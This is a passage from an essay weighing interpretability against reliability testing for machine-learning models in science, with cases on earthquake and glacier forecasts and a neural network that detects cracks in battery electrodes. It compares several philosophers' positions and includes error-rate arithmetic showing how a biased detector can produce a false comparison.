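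Some philosophers doubt that interpretability is a useful aim. The word has no precise, agreed meaning, and people usually want interpretability for another purpose, such as justifying a decision or preventing discrimination. If testing achieves that purpose, they may not need to interpret the model. Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, takes a similar approach to medicine. He thinks opacity is a problem if it makes a model less likely to work on new patients or leads doctors to use it badly.

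The National Academies call interpretability critical for trust, along with reproducibility, verification, validation and uncertainty quantification. But none of their three tiers of acceptance criteria explicitly requires an interpretable model, even for controlling a reactor or a fusion plasma. The criteria are tests, records and safeguards, so they are closer to Durán and Formanek's position than to Rudin's.

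### When reasoning becomes cheap

AI may change which kinds of evidence are hardest to get. In *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, DeBardeleben (2026), of Los Alamos National Laboratory, argues that hypotheses, programs and analyses would become plentiful if AI did nearly all computer-based scientific work better, faster and more cheaply than people. Science would then be limited, the paper argues, by the continued scarcity of good choices of what to study, access to the physical world, well-supported conclusions and accountable institutions.

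DeBardeleben imagines a search for a material that can survive extreme conditions. AI agents propose 10,000 compositions and use simulations to reduce them to 40. The laboratory chooses six to make, but the instrument schedule has room for only two. Better reasoning could improve each choice, and DeBardeleben accepts that AI will also make checking easier. But AI cannot supply a measurement nobody has made, and only an institution can accept responsibility for a risk.

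In his view, the record of how a result came about is part of the result. A reviewer should be able to trace a conclusion back to the measurements and see where someone made a judgement. The record has to begin with the agent's first action, because reconstructing it later is unreliable. After an experiment, a separate review should decide whether the result counts as evidence. Laboratories should specify which actions an agent may only recommend, which need approval and which it may take alone, and name an owner for any that could have serious consequences. This fits the view of Bruynseels and colleagues that people can rely on a model but should reserve trust for people and organisations.

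If DeBardeleben is right, explanations of models will also become easy to produce, since much of that work happens on a computer. Laboratories could then have far more explanations than they can test. The explanations would be most useful for deciding which experiments to run.

Mathematics is an exception, as DeBardeleben acknowledges, because computers can check proofs without physical experiments. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that a model had produced when given about 4,000 open problems. The program Lean can check many of the proofs.

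### When no decisive experiment is possible

Scientists cannot cause a large earthquake to test an aftershock forecast, but they can use past ones. Mignan and Broccardo tested their formula on 57 large earthquakes that they had not used to fit it. Researchers can also publish forecasts before the next earthquake and check them against what happens. DeBardeleben expects old measurements to become more valuable if laboratories have recorded how they made them, and his argument applies well to earthquake data. He also recognises that robotic laboratories help less in fields that depend on unique observations.

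Past records are less helpful for a forecast like that of the Humboldt Glacier's ice loss by 2100. Durán and Formanek concede that in climate science, where data are scarce, the justification comes largely from expert knowledge, which they consider weak on its own. Their approach therefore offers the least support when direct testing is most difficult.

Interpretability is especially useful in such cases, because experts can judge a stated mechanism much better than thousands of unexplained numbers. If a model predicts faster ice loss because meltwater reduces friction under the glacier, researchers can test that step now by measuring water pressure and sliding speed, although they cannot test the whole forecast. The forecast could still be wrong even if several steps pass, for example if the model left out another process.

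Good records and accountable institutions let others find mistakes and establish who must answer for them, but a well-documented forecast from a responsible laboratory can still be false. When no direct test is possible, scientists also need evidence about the mechanism.

### One model, three uses

Suppose a laboratory has a neural network that finds cracks in X-ray images of battery electrodes. It could use the network to choose which electrodes to measure in detail, to support a published claim that fast charging causes more cracks, or to adjust the X-ray beam automatically during an experiment. The table shows how each position applies to this example.

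| | Choosing samples | Supporting a published claim | Controlling the beam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rudin | Acceptable as part of discovery | Look for a readable model first | Use a readable model if one performs as well |
| Durán and Formanek | Acceptable if the network is reliable enough | Acceptable with strong evidence of reliability | Acceptable with evidence from the conditions of use |
| Duede | Acceptable | Accuracy on held-out images is not enough | Needs transparency if the stakes are high |
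| Sullivan | Acceptable as a source of possibilities | Needs evidence that the patterns it finds are cracks | Outside her argument, which concerns understanding |
| DeBardeleben | Keep some beam time to test the program's assumptions | Needs traceable evidence and a separate review | Needs fixed limits and a named owner |

All five positions allow an opaque network to suggest which samples to measure, as long as nobody treats its suggestions as results. The laboratory should still measure some samples the network ranked low.

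Rudin and supporters of reliabilism agree on more about controlling the beam than the table suggests. Ordinary software can enforce a maximum X-ray dose whatever the network recommends, and engineers can test that limit without understanding the network. Developers can also build a network that, all else being equal, never recommends a higher dose for a more damaged sample. Rudin includes such lightly constrained models in her spectrum of interpretability, and a supporter of reliabilism would welcome a property that engineers can verify. They would still disagree about whether the rest of the network may remain opaque. Sullivan argues in a later paper, *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, that when scientists use a model to understand something, a greater risk of harm from error calls for more validation and more transparency. The same reasoning would favour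 both here.

They conflict most over the published claim. Suppose the network labels 10,000 images, and an expert checks a random 200 and finds ten mistakes. The error rate is then about 5%, probably between 2% and 9%. Duede would presumably still want to know how the network reached its answers. That seems too strict for a simple count of cracks, because the expert checked a random sample of the same images the claim is based on.

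But an average error of 5% could still produce a false comparison. Suppose 20% of electrodes have cracks, whether they were charged slowly or quickly, and the network detects all of them. If it also wrongly reports cracks in 2% of the uncracked slow-charged electrodes and 10% of the uncracked fast-charged ones, it will report cracks in 21.6% of the first group and 28% of the second. Fast charging will appear to cause cracks, even though the network is right about 95% of the time.

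The expert could discover this by checking the two groups separately. With 100 images from each, she would expect about two errors in one group and eight in the other, which is a reason to check more images but not proof that the error rates differ. An explanation might have shown her where to look, for example by revealing that the network responds to brightness and that fast-charged electrodes look brighter. Rudin describes a similar case in medicine, where a network used the word "portable" on X-ray images, which referred to the equipment and not the patient. A test can reveal such a fault only if it includes cases where the shortcut fails, and people may not think to include them until they have some idea of what the model uses.

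Rudin would have the team look for a readable method of identifying cracks, perhaps from their measured length, width and contrast, before relying on the network. Under Durán and Formanek's position, the team could spend that time checking more images instead. The team would have little reason to prefer the network if the readable method were equally accurate, but it cannot know that without trying the method.
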